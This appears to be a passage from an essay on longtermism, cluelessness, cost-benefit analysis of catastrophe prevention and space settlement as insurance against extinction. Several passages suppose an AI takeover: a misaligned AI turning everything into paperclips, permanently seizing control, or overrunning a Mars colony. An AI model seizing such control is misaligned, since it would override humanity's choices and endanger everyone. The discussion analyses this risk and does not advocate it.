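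Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities, those that new evidence could easily change. A donor can act on a fragile probability while paying for research that might improve it. On this view, she should use her best guess for p and fund bednets if that guess is below 36%.

### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, thinks the uncertainty goes deeper, because we can picture many possible outcomes only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) gives the example of a takeover by an AI that doesn't share our values, which could mean that the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips or that it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. The possibilities we have considered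 may also be a biased sample, since people notice ideas that interest them or that their friends discuss.

He applies this to research on controlling dangerous AI systems. He supposes that the research might lower the probability of a permanent AI takeover by two percentage points, or raise it by one, for instance by making AI companies complacent. He says he made these numbers up. Since his inputs lie on both sides of zero, it isn't surprising that the answer does too, so the model illustrates his view without supporting it. Greaves and MacAskill, whom he quotes, don't think any reasonable range of probabilities includes one on which spending $100 on AI safety saves as few as 0.001 lives. Neither side has measured how often such research backfires.

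DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, turns the argument into three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding is too coarse for any two acts.

Concern for the total good therefore gives us no reason to prefer one act to another. DiGiovanni still thinks some things matter, because we have other reasons to be honest and compassionate.

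One could reply that the effects we haven't thought of cancel out in expectation, as they do in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that each new effect we discover should change what we expect of the rest, so the rest can't stay perfectly balanced. A reader objected that if we can learn from these discoveries which way our estimates are wrong, we can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, and that we can't tell which is right overall.

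DiGiovanni also quotes Lewis's argument that people do better than chance on hard geopolitical forecasts, so their guesses about which acts are better should be worth something. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has a track record of forecasting effects on the whole future. That is true, but it is a reason to give such guesses little weight rather than none, and with stakes this large, even a little weight could determine which act we should choose.

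The argument may prove too much, because taken literally it implies that we have no impartial reason to prefer preventing a nuclear war to starting one. Many people will conclude that one of the premises must be false, though it is hard to say which. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (June 2026) offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive criticism.

### Setting aside what we can't assess

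Most people think the donor in the example should fund bednets, because she knows that a saved life is worth more than a wish and has no idea what will happen to the world's resources. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a theory called bracketing. In the bottom-up version, she sets aside everyone for whom she can't tell which option is better and decides based on the rest. In the top-down version, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, she can tell which option is better. Both versions leave only the two children to consider, so bednets are better by 10 units to 1.

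(Kollin and colleagues use a range of 30% to 80% for p. On that range, bednets are never better than the wish for people in the future, so the donor would have no reason to set those people aside. The example works as they intend if the range starts below 30%.)

Bracketing has problems. The bottom-up version can rule out an option that would turn out better whatever happened. Both versions can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, although Kollin and colleagues argue that someone who plans ahead can avoid losing value through such cycles. Our acts also change who will exist, so we may have to compare regions of space and time instead of people. DiGiovanni himself worries that any way of grouping the effects may be arbitrary.

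If bracketing is correct, the number of future lives usually doesn't affect the decision. Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours work with near-term benefits, but that depends on whether we are clueless about the far future in a given case. A donor who is confident that her project makes extinction less likely, and that survival would be good, has no reason to set future people aside.

### Whether survival would be good

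The case for preventing extinction assumes that a surviving civilisation would contain more happiness than suffering. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −k, and that a surviving civilisation has a probability b of a bad future. Survival then has positive expected value if 1 − b is greater than bk, or

b < 1/(1 + k).

If the worst futures are as bad as the best are good, k is 1 and survival is worth having as long as a bad future is less likely than a good one. If the bad futures are ten times as bad, b has to be below about 9%, and if they are a hundred times as bad, below about 1%. The number of future lives isn't in the formula because it multiplies both sides equally, so learning that the future is large can't settle whether survival would be good.

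One reason for optimism is that people usually try to make their own lives better, while few want suffering for its own sake. As they gain more control over the world, we might expect it to contain more of what they want. Karnofsky adds that life has improved dramatically over the past several hundred years and could improve much further. Survivors could also change their minds, which nobody can do after extinction. If k is 10 but survivors would end nine out of ten bad futures before they did much harm, b could be as high as 50%.

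But the improvement in human lives hasn't extended to farmed animals, and most minds in the future might not be human. Jacy Anthis, commenting on Karnofsky's GiveWell post, listed factory farming, wild animals on newly settled planets, sentient machines and simulations as possible sources of suffering on a vast scale. These beings might have no say in their treatment. People with cruel or indifferent values might also gain permanent control, and they are the least likely to change course.

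The answer also depends on what would happen if humanity didn't survive. After an asteroid impact, the resources of space might go unused or be used by another species. After an AI takeover, the AI might settle space itself, and DiGiovanni doubts that we can tell whether that would be worse than settlement by humans. A donor can therefore be confident about the value of preventing an impact but unsure about the value of preventing a takeover.

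Survival seems more likely to be good than bad if we count happiness and suffering equally, though the evidence is thin. Someone who gives much more weight to suffering could reasonably conclude the opposite, and would then want to spend money on preventing the worst futures instead of on making survival more likely.

### Considerations that reverse the answer

Bostrom discussed this kind of uncertainty in a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. A crucial consideration is one that would overturn our conclusion about what to do if we took it into account. In his example, voting seems worthwhile at first because it might help the better candidate win. It seems pointless once we notice that a single vote almost never decides an election, and worthwhile again once we notice that a deciding vote would affect millions of people.

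His argument about astronomical waste has a similar history. The loss from delay favours haste, but the far greater loss from extinction favours caution. The chance that growth will shorten the most dangerous period favours haste again, unless the growth is itself dangerous. Anyone who stopped at one of these steps would have been confident of an answer that the next step reversed. DiGiovanni takes the number of reversals so far as evidence that more will follow.

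Suppose there are n considerations that we haven't yet found, and that each independently has a probability f of reversing the answer. The probability that our present answer is still right after all of them is

(1 + (1 − 2f)ⁿ)/2.

With five considerations and a 20% chance of reversal for each, this is about 54%. If being wrong does as much harm as being right does good, the expected benefit falls to about 8% of the original estimate. For AI safety at 10²⁴ future lives, that still leaves nearly 80 billion lives per $100. Someone willing to use a single figure for f should therefore continue with the project. If she can say only that f is between 20% and 60%, she can't be sure that the expected benefit is positive, because at 60% an odd number of considerations makes it slightly negative.

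Bostrom's suggestions included avoiding irreversible steps and paying for more analysis. This is sensible advice for a funder who has time to wait. DiGiovanni doubts that leaving the decision to later generations avoids the problem, since we can't be sure how our choices will affect what those generations do.

### Doing tangible good

Karnofsky answered in a 2014 post for GiveWell that a donor who sees no reliable way to make a huge difference to the far future may do best to "make a small but robustly positive difference to the present," which doesn't require knowing how the benefits will spread.

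Karnofsky's historical evidence includes the developers of the steam engine and the many people who made smaller contributions to economic growth. He thought that civilisation as a whole had served the far future better than any individual planner had, and that people should therefore look for places where they can do more good than others in a similar position.

Karnofsky also thought that tangible work teaches people more. A charity that distributes bednets can find out whether people use them, whereas a project meant to affect the distant future may get no feedback for centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser suggested to him that the greatest benefit of supporting GiveWell's recommended charities might have been increasing GiveWell's own influence and ability to learn. Karnofsky replied that this would be no accident, because doing something well often leads to such benefits.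 But he thought that people who understand a long shot well enough to judge it should go ahead with it.

His historical evidence covers only a few centuries, in which the same progress also produced nuclear weapons and factory farms. It supports the claim that ordinary good works have helped people so far, but is much weaker evidence about their effects over millions of years. Brian Tomasik, in a comment on the post, accepted that faster civilian technology is good for the next few decades, but thought the claim that it improves the far future needed much more argument. Anthis could easily imagine technological progress and economic growth harming people in the future.

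Greaves and Mogensen raise the same difficulty about bednets. We can be sure that a bednet protects a child without knowing whether its indirect effects are good, and if those effects matter far more than the child's life, we learn little about the total from being sure about the child. Karnofsky's partial reply is to give some weight to the possibility that arguments about the far future are mistaken. If they are, the donor has still saved a child, while a failed attempt to shape the distant future may have helped nobody.

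Preventing extinction has an advantage here, because its main long-run effect is unusually easy to predict. If humanity dies out, it will stay extinct, whereas a change in population or economic growth can lead to almost anything. DiGiovanni, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä, asks two questions that help show how far this advantage goes. The first is whether a project would bring about the change it aims at without side effects that outweigh it, and the second is whether that change would be good.

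Searching for asteroids has few obvious ways of making extinction more likely, although it may help someone who wants to misuse a method of deflecting them. A person who thinks survival is good can therefore be more confident about the direction of the search's long-run effects than about those of bednets, even though the search changes the probability of extinction very little. AI safety research could reduce that probability far more, but it could also speed up the development of dangerous systems or make companies complacent. A funder should look for evidence of how often it has these effects before relying on the larger estimated reduction.

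## Whether safety spending would differ without the far future

A funder can set aside most of these doubts if saving the lives of people now alive is enough to justify safety spending. In the opening example, the size of the future affected the choice only when the project was worth funding on the large figure but not on the modest one. Whether this is true of real safety work depends on how much risk people face, how much of it a programme removes, and what else the money could buy.

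### Whether the far future has decided anything yet

In *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making*, Lundgren and Kudlek doubt that the far future is ever a "difference-maker" when we decide what we ought to do. Their main complaint about strong longtermism is that it would permit harming people now alive, but they raise this doubt even against longtermists who accept that implication. They apply it to existential risk as well as to slavery. They argue that the interests of the next few generations already give us good reason to prevent extinction, so longtermists have yet to produce a decision that changes when we look further ahead.

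Ord replied in the forum discussion in October 2024 that he doesn't accept strong longtermism himself. He also didn't see why agreeing with traditional morality should count against longtermism, since the agreement would count equally against traditional morality. He thought that if traditional theories also imply that the world should greatly increase its efforts on existential risk, their defenders are conceding a point that longtermists made first, and that if the theories don't imply this, longtermism is distinctive in practice.

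Lundgren answered that the argument is compatible with our doing things that are good for the future. Its conclusion is only that we don't need to think about the far future to know that they are good. This is a fair reply to the first half of Ord's dilemma, because an idea can draw attention to a danger without being needed to justify spending on it. The second half is harder to answer. One reader noticed that Lundgren and Kudlek also object that attention to the far future takes resources away from health and poverty. Longtermism takes nothing extra if near-term interests alone would justify the same spending, and if they wouldn't, then the far future does affect the budget.

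### A calculation that leaves future generations out

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley work out what the United States should spend if future generations don't matter at all. They use the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, which compares the cost of a policy with what people would pay for the reduction in their own risk of death.

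They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next 100 years, they take three estimates from Ord: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 17%.

Spread evenly over the century, this is 1.85% per decade. If a catastrophe kills five billion of the world's nine billion people, each American has a 5/9 chance of being among them. An American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe this decade is therefore 1.03%, or about 1% after allowing for people who die of something else first. That is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

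Their package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list come to about $320 billion, and nearly all of that is for pandemic preparedness, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and nuclear measures get up to $10 billion each.

Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of saving a life is $11.8 million, and its lowest is about $7 million. At the lowest figure, the reduction is worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans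 who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if only their benefits are counted.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With that reduction, the main figure for the value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

### How much depends on the risk estimates

The risk figures are assumptions, and Ord's are from 2020. Some of Shulman and Thornley's supporting evidence is from 2021 and 2022, but they also give 2025 forecasts from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. For AI, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 researchers.

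| Danger | Estimate in the calculation | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% per century | 11% for a thermonuclear war before 2070 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% per century | 7.6% for one that cuts the population by at least a tenth by 2100 |
| Advanced AI | 10% per century | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question |

The later figures don't measure quite the same thing. A thermonuclear war could kill far fewer than five billion people, and scientists disagree about how badly the smoke from burning cities would damage harvests. The superforecasters whose estimates Clancy used gave only a 4% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 1% of humanity by 2100, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's 3% for an existential one.

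A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk. If the package always removes that fraction, its benefits fall below $400 billion once the risk per decade is under about 1.1%. On the authors' better estimate, the package removes over a quarter of the risk, and the threshold drops to 0.23%. The 1.85% figure also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time. If all of Ord's 10% for AI fell within the next 20 years, the total for this decade would be about 6%.

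Nobody has measured how much risk the package would remove. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. It would have to do so in about one in 1,600 to cover its cost. Most people cannot tell these two fractions apart, so the cautious version of the calculation is less secure than its $246 billion margin makes it seem.

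The pandemic measures in the package have better support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Reducing the yearly risk of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. A government can therefore justify the measures without forecasting anything unprecedented.

The AI spending is a small part of the cost, so a smaller reduction in risk would justify it. By the same method, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion would lower it by one in 100,000. If the next $9 billion worked as well, the total reduction would be one in 10,000, over six times the reduction needed, so the spending would still pay for itself if their guess were several times too high.

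### How much to spend on AI

Jones asks what share of its income a society should give up to reduce a single risk of extinction from AI, if people care only about their own lives. Let s be that share, δ the risk, and V the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Let η be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

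With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

His full model assumes that the risk arrives in ten years, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across many random combinations of assumptions, the best level of spending averages over 8% of GDP a year, and in most of them it is at least 1%. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

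Jones notes that spending nothing can be right if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. In his baseline model, this happens when the risk is below about 0.24%. Greaves and MacAskill used 0.1% for the whole century, so at their figure the best choice in the model would be to spend nothing. But in the model, the first $1 billion removes only about one part in 80,000 of the risk, whereas Greaves and MacAskill assumed one part in 100. Someone who expects early safety research to find cheap improvements should fund some of it even when the risk is much lower.

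*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that at a 1% risk of catastrophe, a social planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. That figure is weaker evidence about present interests, because the planner looks ahead indefinitely.

### A foundation has a harder test

A government that will pay $7 million to save a citizen's life can justify a great deal of safety work. A foundation that can save a child with bednets for about $4,000 needs a much lower cost per life. If the package saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, it costs $80,000 per life. With the larger reduction of 0.5 percentage points, it still costs $16,000 per life.

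Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $100 on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. With eight billion people now alive, that saves 0.008 lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 for $100 spent on bednets. AI safety is therefore about a third as good as bednets if only present people count, but about equally good if the next few generations count too.

In the forum discussion of Lundgren and Kudlek's paper, a reader cited an analysis by Laura Duffy that reaches a similar result by a different method, looking less than 200 years ahead. On cautious assumptions, it puts work on existential risk within a factor of ten of a leading bednet charity, and on less cautious ones probably about ten times ahead of it. These figures support Lundgren and Kudlek, because the choice can be made without counting lives a million years from now. They also show how much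 can depend on counting people who will be born in the next century or two.

### The charge of overshooting

Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't rely on arguments about the far future, even when they support the right conclusion, because they justify too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice is worth making for a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that took this seriously could pay scientists in risky fields large salaries to do something else, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To pay for this quickly, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. No democratic government could keep such a policy going, because most people don't care that much about whether future generations exist.

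Jones's model shows how large the demand for safety spending could be. The first positive spending figure in the table is for present people alone. The second is for people who also value their children and grandchildren, and it comes from *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's account of his results. The last two rows come from putting larger values into his equation.

| What people value | Share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
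|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0% | 1% |
| Their own lives | 15.8% | 0.667% |
| Their children and grandchildren too | 29.5% | 0.565% |
| A future worth 1,000 times their own lives | 77% | 0.502% |
| A future worth a million times their own lives | 98.5% | 0.501% |

A future of 10¹⁶ lives is about a million times the present population, so it belongs in the last row. Raising safety spending from 77% to 98.5% of GDP would leave people with less than a tenth as much to live on and would lower the risk of extinction by about one in 56,000.

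Ord disagrees that longtermism has this consequence. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may force its citizens to sacrifice. We already think this about people in other countries, whose lives matter as much as ours but who can't demand everything we have. Other views treat extinction as especially bad without adding up future lives. For instance, a person might feel bound by a partnership between generations that has lasted for 10,000 generations. Ord also points to his actual proposal, which is to raise world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold from under 0.001% of output, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

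Shulman and Thornley criticize only the argument that adds up future lives, and they accept that many longtermists don't rely on it. They reply to Ord that a government can't use the milder arguments to work out how much risk each $1 billion must remove to be worth spending. Ord's limits prevent the worst conclusions, but they don't supply that number. A finance ministry would still have to choose between spending 0.2% and 1% of GDP, and the cost-benefit test at least gives it a way to do so.

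### What is lost by stopping at the test

Shulman and Thornley claim that a government that funded every safety measure that passes the cost-benefit test, and no others, would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave the far future overwhelming weight. They argue that the two policies currently have much the same priorities, and that further spending would have diminishing returns. The most promising measures, such as AI safety research and better biosecurity, already pass the test, and those that fail it reduce existential risk much less. Safety measures also make one another less useful. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either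 one alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever came second would remove only 0.25.

In Jones's model, the spending that people would choose for their own sake removes two-thirds of the risk that money can remove. A total utilitarian would still care about the rest, because removing the remaining 0.17 percentage points would save about 17 trillion expected lives in a future of 10¹⁶. So "almost as much" refers to probability, and the loss in expected lives can still be astronomical. The stronger argument for stopping there is political, since nobody could get a democracy to spend 98.5% of its output on safety, and people who tried might lose the support they need for the first few per cent.

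For this reason, Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit, both privately and publicly, to the cost-benefit test in politics. Present people would then have less reason to fear that longtermists in office would sacrifice them, and both groups could support policies that make both better off.

### Where the far future changes the answer

A refuge is a bunker or remote settlement whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It protects very few people now alive. Suppose one costs $1 billion, holds 1,000 people and lasts for a decade in which the chance of catastrophe is 1.85%. It saves at most 18.5 lives in expectation, worth about $130 million. Suppose the refuge also raises humanity's chance of recovering from the catastrophe, if it happens, by one in 10,000. It would then be worth its cost if recovery meant about 70 million future lives, which is less than one generation.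 So the decision depends on whether it is a loss if future people never exist, but not on whether there would be a billion of them or 10³⁸.

Shulman and Thornley propose a way to fund refuges without asking a government to settle that moral question. Cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. In one precedent, the US Department of Justice counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American would pay $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists can try to persuade people to pay more. In one survey, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that almost causes it, rose from 23% to 50% when the question prompted them to think about long-term consequences.

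Finishing the search for large asteroids would cost $1.2 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an impact this century at one in 150 million. Even if such an impact would kill all eight billion people and the search were certain to prevent it, the search would save only about 53 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, that benefit is worth about $370 million. The search may also find smaller asteroids, but its effect on extinction risk can justify the cost only if future lives count.

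Ord gives full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance this century but puts its existential risk at only 0.1%, because humanity would probably recover. Cutting the chance of nuclear war by one percentage point therefore reduces existential risk by about 0.02 points, while the same cut in Ord's figure for AI reduces it by a full point. Someone who counts only present deaths would pay about the same for either cut, but someone who also counts the future should move money from preventing nuclear war to AI safety. The difference in existential risk is smaller if nuclear war would also make humanity more vulnerable to other dangers.

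An AI that took permanent control and left most people alive would destroy humanity's potential while killing few people. The calculation of a 17% risk nevertheless treats every existential catastrophe from AI as killing five billion people. To the extent that Ord's 10% includes such takeovers, the calculation overstates what present people stand to lose from early death, though they could lose a great deal in other ways.

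### How safe a physics experiment has to be

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) gives an unusually precise example of what counting future lives can change. Around 1999, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. The theoretical arguments against this happening are strong. Physicists also tried to show from observation that the risk was small, since cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or making stars explode more often than we observe.

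Dar and colleagues calculated from the rate of exploding stars that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and called this a safe and stringent bound. Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. He thought that nobody would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. (The bound isn't an estimate, and the true risk may be zero. But if the bound is the only reassurance on offer, Kent argues, it has to be acceptable even if the risk is as high as the bound allows.)

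Kent based his acceptable level of risk on British nuclear waste policy, which allows at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills about five people. An equally strict rule for an accident that kills everyone would allow a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent then included future lives. If the population stays at ten billion and each person lives for 100 years, 10¹⁷ people will live during the billion years for which the Earth should remain habitable. That is about ten million times the present population, so the acceptable risk falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²² per year.

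| Expected cost over ten years | Present lives | Future lives included |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues' bound, 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 | 2 billion |
| Another group's tightest bound, 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 | 2 million |

Both bounds are far too weak to meet the nuclear-waste standard even if only present people count, since the tighter one still allows a risk of 2 × 10⁻¹² per year. Counting future lives makes the standard ten million times stricter, but the bounds fail either way. Counting them does change the result under a looser standard that accepts any experiment causing less than one expected death. The tighter bound meets that standard for present lives but misses it by a factor of two million when we include future ones.

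Some people involved in the decision suggested that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from asteroids, around 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent answers that one danger doesn't excuse adding another, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year. He takes more seriously the objection that physics has benefits. An experiment might have a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many future lives, and anyone who counts the future lives it puts at risk has to count those too.

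A limit of 10⁻²² is also difficult to apply in practice. A respected physical argument is surely far more likely than that to contain a mistake, so no argument could give anyone that much confidence. A regulator who insisted on the figure would in effect ban any experiment for which someone could describe a route to catastrophe. Kent admits that his strictest standards might prove impossible to apply consistently, but he wants to see specific examples before giving them up. His more modest proposal, which is worth adopting whichever figure institutions choose, is that they agree on an acceptable level of risk before they design an experiment and include people with no stake in it in the assessment.

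### Large and overwhelming value

In a 2014 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky suggested that the same acts may be best whether the value of the future is "large" or "overwhelming". The refuge and the comparison with bednets both support him, because counting a few generations is enough to decide them. The remaining asteroid search doesn't, because it matches bednets only if about 10¹⁷ future lives are counted.

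Karnofsky also says that if he didn't think most of his impact might come through future generations, he would probably prefer helping the poor in developing countries to funding scientific research or reducing catastrophic risk, and would be far more interested in animal welfare. His priorities therefore depend on the future counting for a lot, but not on Bostrom's estimate.

In 2021, the philosopher Peter Singer similarly argued in Project Syndicate for reducing the risk of extinction by means that also help people now and in the near future. He accepted that we might be living at the hinge of history, when our choices determine whether humanity settles the galaxy. He thought that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the long-term future, and that it will have been worth doing even if this century turns out not to be unusually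 important.

This is hard to fault as a way of choosing between projects that reduce risk about equally well. It favours vaccines over bunkers, and it protects a funder whose theory about the far future is wrong. As a strict rule, it would exclude refuges and the last part of the asteroid search. Singer also gives no evidence that schooling reduces extinction risk as effectively as work aimed directly at it. A funder who has $10 million for preventing engineered pandemics shouldn't assume that the money would reduce extinction risk as much if it were spent on schools.

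## What follows for investment in space technology

Because Bostrom's argument is about settling space, it can seem to support spending on space technology. Spending now might bring settlement forward, give humanity a second home before a catastrophe destroys the first, or influence who gets the resources of space and on what terms. Evidence for one of these effects does little to support the others.

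### Arriving sooner

By the break-even formula, settling space a year sooner adds one part in a billion to the value of a billion-year future. Raising an already high probability of survival by one in a million is worth about a thousand times as much.

Greaves and MacAskill guess that lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in a million through AI safety work would cost about $100 million. To do as much good just by speeding up settlement, a space programme would have to bring it forward by a year for every $100,000 spent. If their guess is a thousand times too optimistic, the programme could spend $100 million for each year gained and still match AI safety work, but it isn't clear that any programme could manage even that.

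Early spending may also do little to change the date. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation with capable AI and self-copying machines could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and put solar collectors into orbit around the Sun. The collectors would beam back power for more mining. Even if each batch of rock took five years to turn into working collectors, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years.

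The collectors would then power guns that fire probes out of the Solar System. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself on arrival. In the version that uses the most energy, the guns fire two 15-tonne probes toward each of 760 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light, which takes six hours of the collectors' output.

A head start saves little time in a process that grows this fast. The area of the collectors has to increase about 4 × 10¹⁶ times in 31 years, or roughly tenfold every two years, so starting with ten times as many panels would save only about two years. The project depends mainly on machines that can build other machines. Landing people on Mars ten years earlier won't bring the settlement of other galaxies forward by ten years unless those machines also arrive earlier. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that a civilisation that waited a million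 years could still launch the probes with a little of its spare energy. By Ord's figures, it would lose only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies by waiting that long.

They considered their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. A grain of dust could destroy a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light, so they calculated that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies. If dangerous dust were ten times as dense, their formula gives about 700 trillion probes. A heavier machine would make less difference. If it weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take up to 11,400 years, still very short on a cosmic scale.

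If settling space takes more time and work than this, starting early would matter more, because a year of work now might save a year later. The gain would still be only one part in a billion.

### A second home

A settlement on another planet protects humanity only from catastrophes that don't reach it. The table compares an independent settlement on Mars with a refuge on Earth, using Ord's estimates of existential risk for this century.

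| Danger | Ord's estimate | Settlement on Mars | Refuge on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | Survives nearly all of them | Survives most, with enough food |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | Survives unless someone attacks it | Survives if it is far from any target |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | Survives if it keeps infected people out | Survives if its occupants seal it in time |
| Hostile AI | 10% | Probably falls soon after the Earth | Falls with the Earth |

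On these figures, nearly all the protection a settlement could add is against engineered disease. Distance helps because most infections would become apparent during the voyage to Mars, which takes about six months.

A space settlement counts as a backup only if it can survive without supplies from Earth. The settlers would need to make their own air, water, food, medicines and spare parts, and also the machines that make the spare parts. A settlement that could make everything except computer chips would last only until its stock of chips ran out. Nobody knows how many people a self-sufficient settlement would need, but better automation would lower the number.

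If it took a million settlers, the transport alone would be formidable. Suppose each settler needs ten tonnes of equipment and a ship can land 100 tonnes. That would require 100,000 landings. Ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months, when the planets align, so finishing in 20 years would mean sending about 11,000 ships in each of nine launch seasons.

A refuge on Earth could be ready much sooner than a Mars settlement, and its occupants would emerge to a planet with breathable air and normal gravity. Suppose a Mars settlement becomes independent halfway through the century and would survive half of the engineered pandemics that would otherwise end humanity. If Ord's 3% risk is spread evenly over the century, the settlement lowers that risk by 0.75 percentage points. Refuges that opened within five years and worked equally well would lower it by 1.4 points.

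If the refuges and the settlement both existed and failed independently, the settlement would add about 0.4 percentage points to what the refuges achieved. In a billion-year future, that is worth nearly 4 million years of earlier arrival, so insurance is a far better reason than speed to settle Mars. But this calculation assumes that the settlement could survive without Earth in 50 years and that Ord's estimate for pandemics is right. A funder should also ask whether the same money would reduce the risk more if spent directly on preventing pandemics.

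Ćirković is more enthusiastic. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he accepts that refuges, food stockpiles and seed or data banks could help humanity survive longer on Earth, but says that many of these measures might work better in space. He also argues that if we never develop extensive space technology, a natural disaster will kill us long before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. He puts the risk of extinction from a large asteroid at about 10⁻⁸ a year. At that rate, humanity would last 100 million years on average, while the Earth should remain habitable for roughly a billion.

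This is a good argument for leaving the Earth eventually. But at that rate, waiting another century carries only a one-in-a-million risk, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the asteroid risk is far lower.

### How SpaceX uses the argument

When SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it presented settlement as insurance. Its prospectus calls reliance on one planet "a single point of failure" that carries existential risk, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. Part of Musk's pay depends on a permanent colony of at least one million people on Mars, as Condon (2026) reported in *‘We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs’*, a headline that quotes the prospectus. This pay is in shares that could be worth $600 billion or more, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk receives them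 only if the company's market value also reaches $7.5 trillion.

As reported, neither condition requires the colony to be able to survive without Earth. A city of a million people that still depended on supply ships could earn Musk his shares while giving humanity almost no protection.

Musk had already moved the Moon ahead of Mars in his plans. In a February 2026 post quoted in NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?*, he wrote that "the overriding priority is securing the future of civilization, and the Moon is faster". He thought a city on the Moon might take less than ten years and one on Mars more than 20, according to Entrepreneur's *SpaceX Wants to Build a City on the Moon in 10 Years* (2026). Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, which makes a city there quicker to build. The short trip also makes the city a worse refuge from disease, because many infections take longer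 than two days to cause symptoms.

Musk's stated aim and Bostrom's conclusion both put reducing existential risk first. But Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed does not favour a city on Mars over a refuge, a vaccine or a treaty. That choice depends on how much each would reduce the risk and what it would cost.

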